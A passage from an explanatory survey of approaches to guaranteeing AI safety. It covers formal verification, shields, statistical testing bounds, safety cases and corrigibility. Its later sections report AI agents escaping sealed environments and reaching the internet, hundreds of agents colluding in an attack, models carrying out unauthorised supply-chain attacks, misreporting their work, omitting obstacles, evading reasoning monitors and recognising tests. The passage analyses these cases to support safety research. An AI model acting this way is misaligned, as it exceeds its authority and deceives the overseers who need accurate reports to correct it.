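- **The verifier** shows how far the system meets the specification according to the world model. Level 1 is improvised testing. At level 6 the tests would cover every input if they ran forever, and at level 8 the verifier also knows, at any moment, how much it has not yet covered. Level 9 gives a sound upper limit on the probability of failure, which may be zero, and level 10 adds a proof short enough for people to read. Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need level 8 or above.

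The system can be a neural network that nobody understands, as long as the verifier can establish the result. Developers can also replace a network with ordinary code that does the same job and verify the code.

The levels can differ within one system. Engineers might model a car's sensors rigorously and the people around it loosely. Nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do, so engineers can list a range of possible actions and require the car to be safe for all of them. But a weak part undermines the others, so a flawless proof that the car is safe in a simulator gives little assurance about real roads if nobody can inspect the simulator.

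Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't provide this assurance, because testers miss failures and conditions change. A self-driving car might cover a million miles safely, but other drivers could then get used to such cars and drive more aggressively around them. They also note that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that better theory later brought the rate below 0.4% per decade. This supports the case for good models more strongly than the case for proofs, because engineers made bridges safer without proving that one couldn't fall.

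### A shield on a small grid

A safety shield is a component that sits between a controller and the machine it steers, blocking dangerous actions. In a toy example, a robot moves around a warehouse floor divided into a grid of three rows and four columns.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | floor | floor | floor | floor |
| **B** | floor | belt | belt | open shaft |
| **C** | floor | floor | floor | floor |

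At each step the robot can go up, down, left or right, or stay put. A move into an outer wall leaves it where it is. A belt cell carries it one cell to the right, whatever action it selects. These rules are the world model, and the specification is "never enter B4".

Blocking moves into B4 is not enough, because a robot that steps onto B2 can no longer avoid the shaft. The shield has to find the cells from which the robot can always avoid harm:

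1. Start with S₀, the set of all cells except B4.
2. Keep a cell only if it has at least one action whose possible results all lie in the current set. In symbols, Sₖ₊₁ contains each cell s in Sₖ for which some action leads only to cells in Sₖ.
3. Repeat until nothing changes.

The first round removes B3, since every action there ends in the shaft. The second removes B2, since every action there ends in B3. The third removes nothing, because a robot on any of the nine remaining cells can stay put. The shield then blocks every action that leaves those nine cells, which is 7 of the 45 combinations of cell and action: right from B1, down from A2, A3 and A4, and up from C2, C3 and C4.

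The proof is that the robot starts in the set, every action the shield permits keeps it there, and at least one such action is always available. So it never reaches the shaft, whatever its controller does. It can still travel between the top and bottom rows through column 1, but it can't fetch a parcel from B2, and a robot that never moves also meets the specification.

The calculation is quick for 12 cells, but five robots on the same floor have 12^5 = 248,832 joint positions, and each further robot multiplies that by 12. A wrong map is a worse problem. If the map omits a belt that runs from A3 down into B3, the shield will let the robot onto A3 and the robot will end up in the shaft, even though the proof is correct for the map.

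Engineers already use the same idea to keep drones and other machines inside a safe region. For self-driving cars, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest monitors that check during the drive whether the model's assumptions still hold. If they don't, a backup system takes over, using a smaller set of rules that rests on weaker assumptions.

### Modelling the physical world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that nobody can model the most important threats accurately enough to prove a system safe against them. Proofs apply to systems of symbols with complete rules, and physics, chemistry and biology have no such rule sets. Engineers formally verified the software that helped land the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021, but the guarantee covered only bugs in the code, not the landing itself or even a faulty transistor in the computer. About half of all Mars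 missions have failed. In an analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for roughly a fifth of the risk, so perfect software would still leave most of it.

Biology is even harder. Dickson thinks that predicting exactly what a new virus does to people would require simulating a whole body over several years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion cells. A whole-body simulation would also need initial measurements, and a team at Google spent years mapping about a millionth of one brain.

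A reader replied to Dickson's post that Dalrymple and colleagues do not propose this. One of their examples is a DNA synthesiser that provably cannot make certain pathogens. Guaranteeing that requires checking orders against known sequences, but not simulating bodies. The reader is right about that example, and the guarantee is worth having. But the check would not catch a harmful sequence that nobody has listed, and Dickson is worried about new pathogens.

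Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers to the general worry that the model may be wrong. The first is to include uncertainty about the model in the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a system proved safe for n steps is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 10,000, this lower bound is about 90% for 1,000 steps but only 37% for 10,000. A useful guarantee therefore requires an extremely accurate model or a short task, and someone still has to establish ε.

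Proponents also argue that an AI that can reliably carry out complicated plans must have a good model of the world, so good models must be possible. But an attacker's model only has to be right about one plan, while the verifier's has to cover everything the system might do. A model inside an AI also doesn't help much if people can't read it. The proponents' third answer is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and building a world model at least means writing them down. This is correct, and a good reason to build world models even when the resulting guarantee is weak.

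Dickson also raises an objection that better science would not remove. Even with a valid proof about a synthesiser, users still have to know that their machine matches the one the proof describes, with no hidden changes or manufacturing defects. Someone using a chatbot over the internet can't check this. Dickson concludes that such proofs would also require continuous physical inspection, which AI companies are unlikely to welcome.

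### Where the projects stand in 2026

The largest test of the idea so far is a £59 million programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, which Dalrymple directed at first. It began in 2024 and aimed to show that powerful AI could do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and to build agreement that such AI should reach users only through a verified "gatekeeper". Nine teams were starting on applications in April 2025, according to the University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* (2025). One Oxford team planned safety specifications and test problems for AI that coordinates electric cars, heat pumps and batteries on the power grid.

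Later that year, ARIA stopped choosing a team to develop the programme's own machine-learning systems. In an interview published that November (ARIA, 2025), the programme's director explained that he now expected many of the necessary capabilities to arrive soon anyway. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page, ARIA also cancelled the second phase of applications to physical systems, though the first-phase projects will run to completion. ARIA attributes the cancellation to AI advancing faster than expected, which it says disproved the hypothesis that risky AI might not become openly available.

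Nora Ammann has since replaced Dalrymple, who is now an adviser. In the programme thesis of May 2026, *Safeguarded AI*, she reports that ARIA moved £18 million from machine learning to tools with which AI agents can write and check formal proofs. She also thinks timely international agreement on a gatekeeper is less likely than before. Cybersecurity is now the programme's first area of application, and the programme will end in late 2027. Teams can apply for funding at any time under the open call in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, but ARIA expects to fund only a few projects.

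Speed and politics, rather than any mathematical result, prompted this retreat from restricting powerful AI. It also moves the programme towards problems where Dickson expects formal verification to work, since proofs about software rely much less on biology than proofs about viruses do. Ammann's thesis partly supports his worry about models, because she expects that as AI takes over proving, trust will depend increasingly on the specifications and assumptions, which people will still have to audit.

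Dalrymple has become more cautious about timing. According to Storyboard18's *World running out of time for AI safety* (2026), he told the Guardian that a complete guarantee of reliability may not arrive in time and that the realistic course for now is to control and limit the damage. Interest in the underlying methods extends beyond Britain. *AI assurance the aim of new DARPA program* (Daigle, 2026) describes an American defence programme that combines machine learning with automated reasoning so that people can verify the result, although the programme did not grow out of guaranteed safe AI.

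### The safe programs that a gatekeeper refuses

Limits remain even when the gatekeeper deals only with software. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes an AI assistant that writes programs and a gatekeeper that reads each one before it runs. The gatekeeper has a rulebook, and every approval needs a certificate, a finite piece of evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The search for a certificate has no time limit. This test is less demanding than the one in Rice's theorem, because the gatekeeper never has to reach a verdict on a program it can't certify.

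Even so, no rulebook can certify all the safe programs and no unsafe ones. Programs like HaltHarm are again the obstacle, because they run some computation and commit the forbidden act, here opening a safe, only if it finishes. A complete rulebook would certify every such program whose computation never halts. Anyone could then solve the halting problem by running the computation while searching for a certificate, since eventually either the computation would finish or the search would find a certificate.

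Violations are easier to certify, because a record of the program opening the safe is enough. Two other rules are that a program's published output must not depend on a secret and that a program must eventually answer every request. For each of these, no set of proof rules can certify every program that complies, and none can certify every program that violates the rule.

For any given sound rulebook, Pérez-Acle also constructs a harmless program that the rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and opens the safe if it finds one. A sound rulebook can't certify such a program, so the search never succeeds and the program never does harm. It is only slightly longer than the code that checks the certificates. Adding it to the rulebook as a special case doesn't help, because there is another program of the same kind that the enlarged rulebook can't certify.

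A time limit makes the question decidable, but a gatekeeper that is always right must sometimes take about as long as running the program in a sealed environment would. This is because a program can, much like M′, run the gatekeeper on its own code and then do the opposite of what the verdict predicts. If the gatekeeper gives its verdict well before the limit, the program has time to do this, and the verdict is wrong. A faster gatekeeper must therefore make mistakes or leave some programs undecided.

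None of this refutes the view that developers should run only proven programs. In the terms of Agarwal's trilemma, developers who follow it keep soundness and give up completeness, and Pérez-Acle accepts that this can work. A gatekeeper needs a checkable list that includes every program it must admit and no forbidden one. His examples include an operating system component that admits an extension only if it can prove the extension safe, and proof-carrying code, in which each program comes with its own proof.

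The drawback is that the gatekeeper refuses some safe programs, and the theorem doesn't determine how many of those anyone wants. Pérez-Acle measured the refusals for some very simple lists. A list that admits only models with no forbidden operation anywhere accepted 71.9% of the safe models with three internal states and 47.3% of those with five. For secrecy, the share fell from 35.3% to 10.9%. These lists are crude, and a better checker would accept more. When he ran all 483,641 valid programs of one to four instructions, more careful methods certified 98.2% of them for safety without an error.

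These programs are tiny or random, so the figures are a poor guide to the programs an AI assistant would write. But the figures do suggest that how much is lost by requiring proof depends much more on the checker and the rule than on undecidability. It is not yet known whether programmers can rewrite refused programs until they pass, as they do with type checkers, when the programs are for the kind of work that makes advanced AI attractive. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds likes the idea of using AI to write verified software but doubts that this approach can compete with generally capable AI. If he is right, companies will keep using the unrestricted systems unless somebody stops them.

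### Testing the approach

Machine-checked proofs are the easiest part to test. A developer can publish the system, the specification, the world model and the proof, and outsiders can run the proof through a small independent checker. Dalrymple and colleagues note that such a checker needs only a few hundred lines of human-written code. Outsiders should also alter the system so that it breaks the specification and see whether the checker still accepts the proof. Part of ARIA's cybersecurity call pays for adversarial evaluation of this general kind.

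Testing whether the restricted class is useful requires a different experiment. Before building anything, researchers could list tasks that people would pay for, from translating old code to running part of a power grid. They would then count how many of these tasks proven and unrestricted systems each complete, and how often the gatekeeper refuses a program that later turns out to be safe. If the proven systems kept up as the tasks got harder, Hatfield-Dodds's objection would be much weaker. If they managed only the easy tasks, the view would amount to proposing that people do without advanced AI.

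The world model needs to be tested in use. Suppose a proof limits failures to one run in 10,000, and a system fails ten times in its first 10,000 runs. If the limit were right and the runs independent, the chance of that many failures would be roughly one in ten million, so something in the guarantee is almost certainly wrong. Investigators would have to find out whether the proof contained an error, the specification permitted the harm, or something happened that the model excluded. Dickson's argument implies that most failures will be of the last kind, especially where people or other living things are involved. Records from monitors that check the model's assumptions during operation would show whether he is right.

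## The view that a small, stated probability of failure is the right target

Even a valid proof of safety may rest on a wrong model of the world, so builders who insist on proof still face some probability of failure. Other researchers accept this and aim for the probabilistic guarantees that Brcic and Yampolskiy consider attainable, which leaves the question of how strong a guarantee is enough. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, think a mathematical guarantee of real-world safety is probably infeasible. They want developers to give a clear argument that others can check, ideally one that sets an upper limit on the probability of catastrophe.

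On this view, a developer states how often a system may fail and then produces evidence that it fails less often than that. Agarwal would also require the developer to state which inputs the claim covers and which it does not.

### What a clean run of tests proves

The simplest evidence is a run of tests without a failure. Suppose a system fails on each use with probability p, independently of every other use. It then passes n tests in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a clean run would be a remarkable piece of luck, so a tester can rule out every p for which this probability is below 5%. The borderline value satisfies

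(1 − p)^n = 0.05.

The solution is p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. So after n clean tests, the failure rate is below about 3/n at 95% confidence, a result statisticians call the rule of three. The 95% describes the testing method, which would pass a system with a higher failure rate less than 5% of the time. At 99.9% confidence, the bound rises to about 7/n. At 95% confidence, a single failure among the n tests raises it from 3/n to about 4.7/n.

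Ten thousand tests are a lot of work if somebody has to design and grade each one. Even if a system passes them all, its failure rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000, or 300 failures a day for a system used a million times a day. Showing that the rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure.

Engineers faced this problem before language models existed. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) argued that statistical testing of life-critical software would take an exorbitant amount of time. They also considered running several separately written versions of a program side by side, but this doesn't solve the problem because nobody can show by experiment that the versions fail independently at such low rates.

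The rule also helps with reading published results. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the September 2026 announcement of the company's flagship model, reports a test of whether a model will go beyond its authorised target when given a difficult or impossible task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. This is clearly a large improvement, but the 0% is hard to interpret without the number of runs, since 100 clean runs would allow a true rate of up to 3% and 1,000 would allow up to 0.3%.

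### Choosing a safeguard to meet a target

If a system has an adjustable safeguard, a developer can choose the failure rate she wants and work back to the safeguard's setting. *Conformal Risk Control* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2022) describes a method for doing this.

Suppose a filter screens requests to a language model, and a higher setting λ makes it stricter. The developer collects n examples of harmful requests. For each example and each setting she records a loss, which is 1 if the request gets through and 0 if the filter stops it. The method also allows losses between 0 and some maximum B, as long as they never rise when λ rises. If R(λ) is the average loss over the n examples and α is the target, she chooses the lowest λ for which

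(n/(n + 1)) · R(λ) + B/(n + 1) ≤ α.

The expected loss on the next request is then at most α. With 999 examples and a target of 1%, the condition becomes (misses + 1)/1,000 ≤ 0.01, so she picks the mildest setting that misses at most nine of them.

The proof is short. If she already had the next request and chose a setting that kept the average loss over all n + 1 requests at or below α, the expected loss on the last one would also be at most α, because any of the n + 1 could equally well have come last. She doesn't know the last request's loss, so she assumes the worst value, B. This can only make the filter stricter, and a stricter filter never increases the loss.

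The argument does not depend on how the filter or the model works, which is an advantage when both are neural networks. Angelopoulos and colleagues applied the method to finding tumours in medical images, labelling photographs and answering questions.

It still needs data. Even with no misses, a target of one in 10,000 requires 9,999 examples, since 1/(n + 1) must be no larger than α. This is about a third of what the rule of three requires, but the guarantee is weaker because it holds on average over all the sets of examples she might have collected, rather than with 95% confidence for the set she has.

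The stated probability of failure is an average over requests too. If 95% of harmful requests are in English and the filter misses 0.5% of those, it can miss 10.5% of those in other languages and still meet a target of 1%. The target also doesn't limit how many harmless requests the filter blocks, so a filter that blocks everything meets any target.

### Staying close to behaviour people already trust

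Instead of filtering a system's output, quantilisation limits how hard the system searches for the best action. Taylor (2016), in *Quantilizers*, was concerned that a system maximising a slightly wrong score will tend to find a strange action that exploits the error. Brcic and Yampolskiy mention quantilisation as a possible source of robustness when a system's reward signal may be corrupt.

A quantilizer starts from a base policy, a probability distribution γ over actions that people consider reasonably safe, such as an imitation of what a human would do. It ranks the actions by their score, keeps the best fraction q of the distribution, and picks at random from that part. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under γ. So for any cost c that is never negative,

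expected cost of the quantilizer ≤ (1/q) × expected cost of the base policy.

For example, suppose one in a million of the plans a human purchasing manager might produce would be disastrous. A quantilizer with q = 1% would pick a disastrous plan at most once in 10,000 times, whereas a maximiser would pick one every time if the faulty score ranked it first. The developer does not have to know which plans are disastrous, or what makes a plan disastrous, because the inequality holds for every cost function.

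The same reasoning applies to the common practice of having a language model write N answers and a scoring model pick the best. An answer can be picked only if it is among the N, so this practice raises its probability, and any expected harm, at most N-fold.

But somebody still has to know that the base policy is safe. If γ is a trained imitation of human behaviour, showing that it causes a disaster less than once in a million times takes about three million tests without a disaster. Repeated use can also make the bound useless, because a system that quantilizes each of ten successive steps with q = 10% could multiply the expected harm by 10^10. Quantilizing over whole ten-step plans keeps the factor at 10, but then the system has to choose the whole plan in advance. The system can also do no better than the best plans the base policy would sometimes produce, so the method suits tasks that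 people can already do fairly well.

### Estimating failures too rare to sample

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) ask whether a tester can estimate the probability of an output without waiting for it to occur, and compare two families of methods.

In importance sampling, a tester finds inputs that make failure more likely, tests mostly those, and then corrects for the oversampling. If P is the real distribution of inputs and Q is the one the tester samples from, each failure on an input x is weighted by P(x)/Q(x). Suppose a model fails only when a request contains a certain word, and one request in a million contains it. A tester who puts the word into every request and sees failures 20% of the time can estimate the overall rate at 0.2 in a million after a few hundred tests. Ordinary sampling would need many millions of tests.

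Activation extrapolation uses numbers inside the model to estimate a failure rate without observing a failure. Before a language model produces a token, it scores every possible token, and in the simplest case it picks the one with the highest score. The tester runs ordinary inputs and records how far the unwanted token's score falls below the highest score. If the gap averages 12 points with a standard deviation of 2 and follows a bell curve, the model will pick the unwanted token about once in a billion times.

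Wu and Hilton tested importance sampling and extrapolation on small language models with one, two or four layers. They first ran about four billion random inputs to measure how often particular tokens appeared, and chose tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They then allowed each method about 65,000 runs. Both did better than ordinary sampling, and importance sampling did better than extrapolation.

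But the estimates from these methods can be much too low. Importance sampling misses failures that the search cannot find, such as those behind a secret password, and extrapolation fails if the bell curve has the wrong shape in its far tail. The experiment also used single tokens and exactly specified input distributions. Nobody has an exact specification of what people will ask a chatbot, and a failure such as helping with a cyberattack cannot be reduced to a single token.

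Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) study larger models and more realistic harms in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. The same query can produce different answers, so each query has an elicitation probability p, the probability that it produces the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be far too small to show up in a test. If the unwanted behaviour is producing a particular harmful text, a tester can calculate p by multiplying the probabilities that the model assigns to each successive token of that text.

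Jones and colleagues then convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), and find that among the worst queries, the logarithm of the share of queries above a given score falls roughly in a straight line as the score rises. Extending the line gives a forecast for a larger number of queries. In a made-up example, the worst of 100 queries has −log p = 20, which is about two in a billion, and the worst of 1,000 has −log p = 15. Each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the worst query's −log p by 0.75, so the worst of a million should have −log p of about 6.3, or a probability of roughly 1 in 560.

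In their experiments, which included help with dangerous chemical synthesis and power-seeking actions, the forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many queries as the tests contained. This range is useful for a developer who tests thousands of queries and expects millions. Forecasting works only if the failures in wider use belong to the same smooth tail as those in the tests. If a failure has a separate cause that is absent from the test queries, the tests provide no data from which to forecast it.

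Developers have since begun to make such forecasts from simulated use. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes a forecast of misaligned behaviour based on simulated employee traffic to Codex, the company's coding agent. The simulation makes the tests resemble real use, but they would still be unlikely to reveal a failure that occurs once in a billion tasks, which is the problem that Jones and colleagues address.

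### Different inputs, linked failures and repeated risks

Every figure so far assumes that use resembles testing. If no input is more than K times as likely in use as it was in testing, the failure rate is at most K times as high. This is the quantilizer inequality again, with K in place of 1/q. Ten thousand clean tests and a K of 20 would allow a failure rate as high as 0.6%. But if some inputs that occur in use could never occur in testing, there is no such K, and no limit follows. Malicious users make this worse because they look for inputs that fail. Even if only one random request in a billion causes a failure, anyone can cause one once somebody has found such a request and posted it online.

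Soon after OpenAI reported the 0% result for GPT-6 Astra, the UK government's AI Security Institute published tests of simulated supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker tampers with software that others rely on. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that GPT-6 Astra was more likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to carry out such attacks without authorisation. The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for Sol, with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. This reverses the earlier result, in which Astra looked far safer than Sol at staying within bounds. Skill may explain part of the reversal, since a weaker model can attempt an attack and fail. Even so, 0% would have been a badly wrong estimate of Astra's general rate of unauthorised action.

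A related difficulty, Agarwal argues, is that to know how often a test wrongly passes a misaligned system, testers need some other way to tell which systems are aligned, and they have only proxies such as reward models. She cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than GPT-3.5 to produce disallowed content. She accepts the figure as a measurement on OpenAI's own test prompts, but it sets no limit on how often GPT-4 produces such content in response to other prompts. A model that recognises tests and behaves better in them would widen the gap between test results and behaviour elsewhere.

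The rule of three also assumes that failures are independent. Suppose 10,000 tests consist of 100 scenarios with 100 small variations each. If the variations of a scenario always pass or fail together, the tester has only 100 independent tests, and the limit is 3%, not 0.03%. When the correlation is weaker, survey statisticians use a rough correction that divides n by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the size of each group and r is the correlation within it. With m = 100 and r = 0.1, the 10,000 tests are equivalent to about 917 independent ones.

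Links between failures also matter once a model is in use. Copies of a model share its weaknesses, so a failure rate of one in a million can mean one failure a day, or none for years and then a great many at once. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (METR, 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents joined the attack on Hugging Face after exchanging messages on a shared board. Counting these as 700 independent failures would make no sense.

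Small risks also accumulate. If each use fails independently with probability p, the chance of at least one failure in n uses is

1 − (1 − p)^n.

At a failure rate of one in a million, the chance of at least one failure is 63% after a million uses and 95% after three million. At one in a billion, a system used a million times a day still has a 31% chance of failing in its first year. The rule of three applies the same arithmetic in reverse. After n tests without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on the failure rate is about 3/n. If the true rate is at that limit, there is a 95% chance of a failure in the next n uses.

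How much this matters depends on the kind of failure. A company that sends out wrong invoices cares how many there are, and the chance of sending at least one matters little. If nobody would recover from a failure, only the first one matters, which is why Yampolskiy considers partial safety insufficient.

### Retesting, staged release and limits on use

The formula for accumulated risk assumes that p never changes. A constant 1% risk per year adds up to 63% over a century, but if the risk starts at 1% and halves every year, the total stays below 2% forever. Defenders of probabilistic targets can therefore accept the formula and reply that developers should keep lowering the rate. It is uncertain whether developers will do so, since more capable systems may do more damage when they fail.

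Each use of a system is also a test. If it handles a million requests in a day without a failure, the limit is 3 in a million. This assumes that every failure is noticed. If a monitor catches a fraction r of failures, n uses without an alert give a limit of 3/(rn), so missing half of the failures doubles the limit.

A new version also makes much of the evidence about the previous one obsolete. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, planned to follow it with GPT-6.1 Astra in October, and released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). At that pace, a developer can't count on years of failure-free use of a single version.

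Developers can check their forecasts against real use. Before release, they could publish a 95% upper limit on the rate of each kind of failure, and six months later they could publish the observed rates. If more than about one in 20 of the limits turned out too low, the method would be overconfident. This wouldn't work for catastrophes, so developers would have to count less serious precursors instead.

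Staged release limits the damage while the developer gathers evidence. Suppose a developer multiplies use by ten after each stage without failures. After n clean uses, the limit on the failure rate is 3/n, so the next 10n uses could include about 30 failures, whatever n is. If use only doubles, the figure is 6. Slower growth therefore limits the number of unexpected failures. But even six failures would be unacceptable if each were a catastrophe, so staged release suits harms from which people can recover.

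OpenAI both trains and releases models in stages. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported that in August 2026 the company put on hold its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful behaviour, and did smaller runs first to gather evidence of alignment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three later stages: research in sealed environments, use by employees, and release to the public. A model needs a safety review to move from one to the next.

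A developer can also restrict how people use a system, either to exclude kinds of request that the tests did not cover, which keeps K small, or to make each failure less harmful. OpenAI now holds that developers should train frontier models without live internet access. If a model then attempts something it shouldn't, the attempt is less likely to reach anyone outside the company, though the model is no less likely to make it. The drawback is that the model can't practise tasks on the live internet.

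### Safety cases

The acceptable failure rate has to depend on the harm, and none of these measures determines it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Suppose a failure kills 1,000 people and the system is used a million times a day. To keep expected deaths below one a year, the failure rate has to stay below about 3 in a trillion. Showing that by testing alone would take about a trillion tests without a failure, which is 3,000 years of use at that rate.

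Developers therefore have to combine tests with other evidence, which they can do in a document called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The idea comes from other safety-critical industries. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough, meaning that it doesn't pose unacceptable risk, though somebody still has to decide what counts as unacceptable.

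A safety case can make a tiny probability easier to test by breaking it into larger ones. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model to attempt something harmful, a monitor to miss the attempt and the model to escape a sealed environment. If each of these happens at most once in 1,000 times, the combined probability is at most one in a billion. Supporting that figure would take about 3,000 tests of each step without a failure, instead of three billion tests of the whole system. (If each of the three claims has 95% confidence, all three together have only about 85%.) But the multiplication is valid only if each figure holds when the earlier steps have gone wrong. A model clever enough to escape its environment may well be clever enough to fool the monitor, so testers have to measure how the monitor performs against models of that kind.

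On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier RL run. The company calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because models behave in new and complex ways at each level of capability.

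According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the guidelines say developers should clean up training data so that models don't earn rewards for cheating, track how often models recognise tests, and set levels of recognition that block further progress. Developers should also attack their own sealed environments, keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, and monitor the agents live. The guidelines cover only RL training, not deployment.

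Under the rules reported in IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, several senior managers, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, should review each safety case, and any one of them should be able to veto the training run. The managers responsible for the run should answer for the safety case in their performance reviews. If nobody acknowledges a high-priority alert in time, the run should pause automatically.

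The last rule addresses a weakness that had just been discovered. The procedures Help Net Security described in August required staff to pause an activity if they could not establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert was false. On 20 September an agent in training got around its internet restrictions and reached a public chatbot. Mint reports that the monitor raised an alert after 15 minutes but the run continued for roughly another two and a half hours, so the response, rather than the monitor, was apparently too slow. A safety case that assumed a 30-minute response would have been wrong about something that is easy to measure in a drill.

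Most of these guidelines concern procedures, and even good procedures don't yield a probability of failure. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz considers them a good list and far better than current practice, but doubts that following all of them would amount to a safety case for a sufficiently advanced system. He also worries about relying on lists of risks, and wants OpenAI to count an attempt as an incident even if a safeguard stops it. This makes statistical sense because, if safeguards stop 99 attempts in 100, counting all attempts gives the developer about 100 times as much data as counting only the successful ones.

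OpenAI's decision to resume training shows what kind of evidence it accepts in practice. After the September incident, it paused training of its most capable models for 11 days and set teams of agents to break out of its research systems. The agents found new software flaws, escaped from sealed environments and reached the live internet. OpenAI fixed the flaws and resumed training on 1 October. In a statement reproduced in The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, it said it had found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors.

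A deliberate search of this kind finds rare weaknesses much faster than random testing, for the same reason that importance sampling does. But it doesn't give a failure rate, and a stronger model might find weaknesses that these agents missed. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that two outside safety organisations, METR and Redwood Research, had found several more vulnerabilities in a pilot review earlier in the year. One would have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the reviewers it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

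OpenAI has since proposed applying a similar principle to the whole industry. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), its leaders want companies to demonstrate adequate safeguards before their models pass each agreed level of capability. For the first level, the criteria would focus on whether people can still monitor the models. The proposal leaves open how anyone would enforce the limits. It would measure capability partly by how well a model predicts text, and outsiders can't verify the figures OpenAI has published for its own models.

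### The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI announced on the same day as its guidelines that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned for October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar in terms of staying within scope and authorisation". In some tests it also did not accurately tell users what it had done. It continued with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools when that might be unsafe.

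The model had improved in another way. Mint reports that it was less likely to give up when a task became difficult, and that OpenAI had to weigh this persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions. A model that keeps trying has more chances to take such actions. A single score for overall quality could easily have hidden the problem.

OpenAI plans to find the cause of the deceptive behaviour, reward the right behaviour in further training and build later GPT-6 models on the same base, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly cancels GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*. The decision to cancel the release is evidence that internal tests can stop a commercially important model, but weaker evidence that OpenAI has a fixed standard. Jain compared GPT-6.1 Astra with the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, and said it did worse on deception and on staying within its authority. Requiring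 each model to be no worse than the last prevents sudden deterioration, but it doesn't show that the last one was safe enough.

The release of GPT-6.2 Astra seven weeks later makes the standard harder to identify. According to the summary of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the new model performed about as well as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when it reported on its work. In some tests, it was also better at evading monitors of its written reasoning. So OpenAI withheld one model partly because it was worse than GPT-6 Astra at reporting on its work, then released another that was also worse. The decline may have been much smaller this time, or improvements elsewhere may have outweighed it. Outsiders could judge this if OpenAI published the failure rates of all three models and the highest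 rate it would accept.

Such a target is easily achievable for failures of this kind. About 3,000 test runs on realistic tasks without a failure would support a claim that the model exceeds its authority in fewer than one task in 1,000. Once people were using the model, monitors could show within days whether the claim held. The same method could not support a claim of 3 in a trillion for a failure that kills 1,000 people. For that kind of failure, OpenAI would have to rely on limiting what the model can access.

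## The view that control should mean accepting correction

If testing can't rule out rare disasters, people need some way to step in when one begins. Some researchers therefore want control to mean that a system lets its overseers correct it and switch it off. They call such a system corrigible. This requires less than obedience to every order, since the system may otherwise pursue its task in its own way.

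Nate Soares and colleagues gave the idea a precise form in 2015. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, restates their five demands:

- The system shuts down when someone presses its shutdown button.
- It does not stop people from pressing the button.
- It does not press the button itself or get someone else to press it.
- Any system it builds also accepts shutdown.
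- Otherwise it pursues its task as usual.

This view is one way to address the survey's question of whether implicit, aligned and delegated control are possible. Under all three, corrigibility requires the system to accept correction. The self-driving car may take its passenger to the gym, provided it stops when he presses the button. The "Disobey!" paradox does not arise, because "off" is a definite state that a machine can reach. Brcic and Yampolskiy also list "uninterruptibility", the claim that under certain conditions nobody can turn an intelligent agent off, as an open question with results on both sides.

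### Paying a machine to shut down

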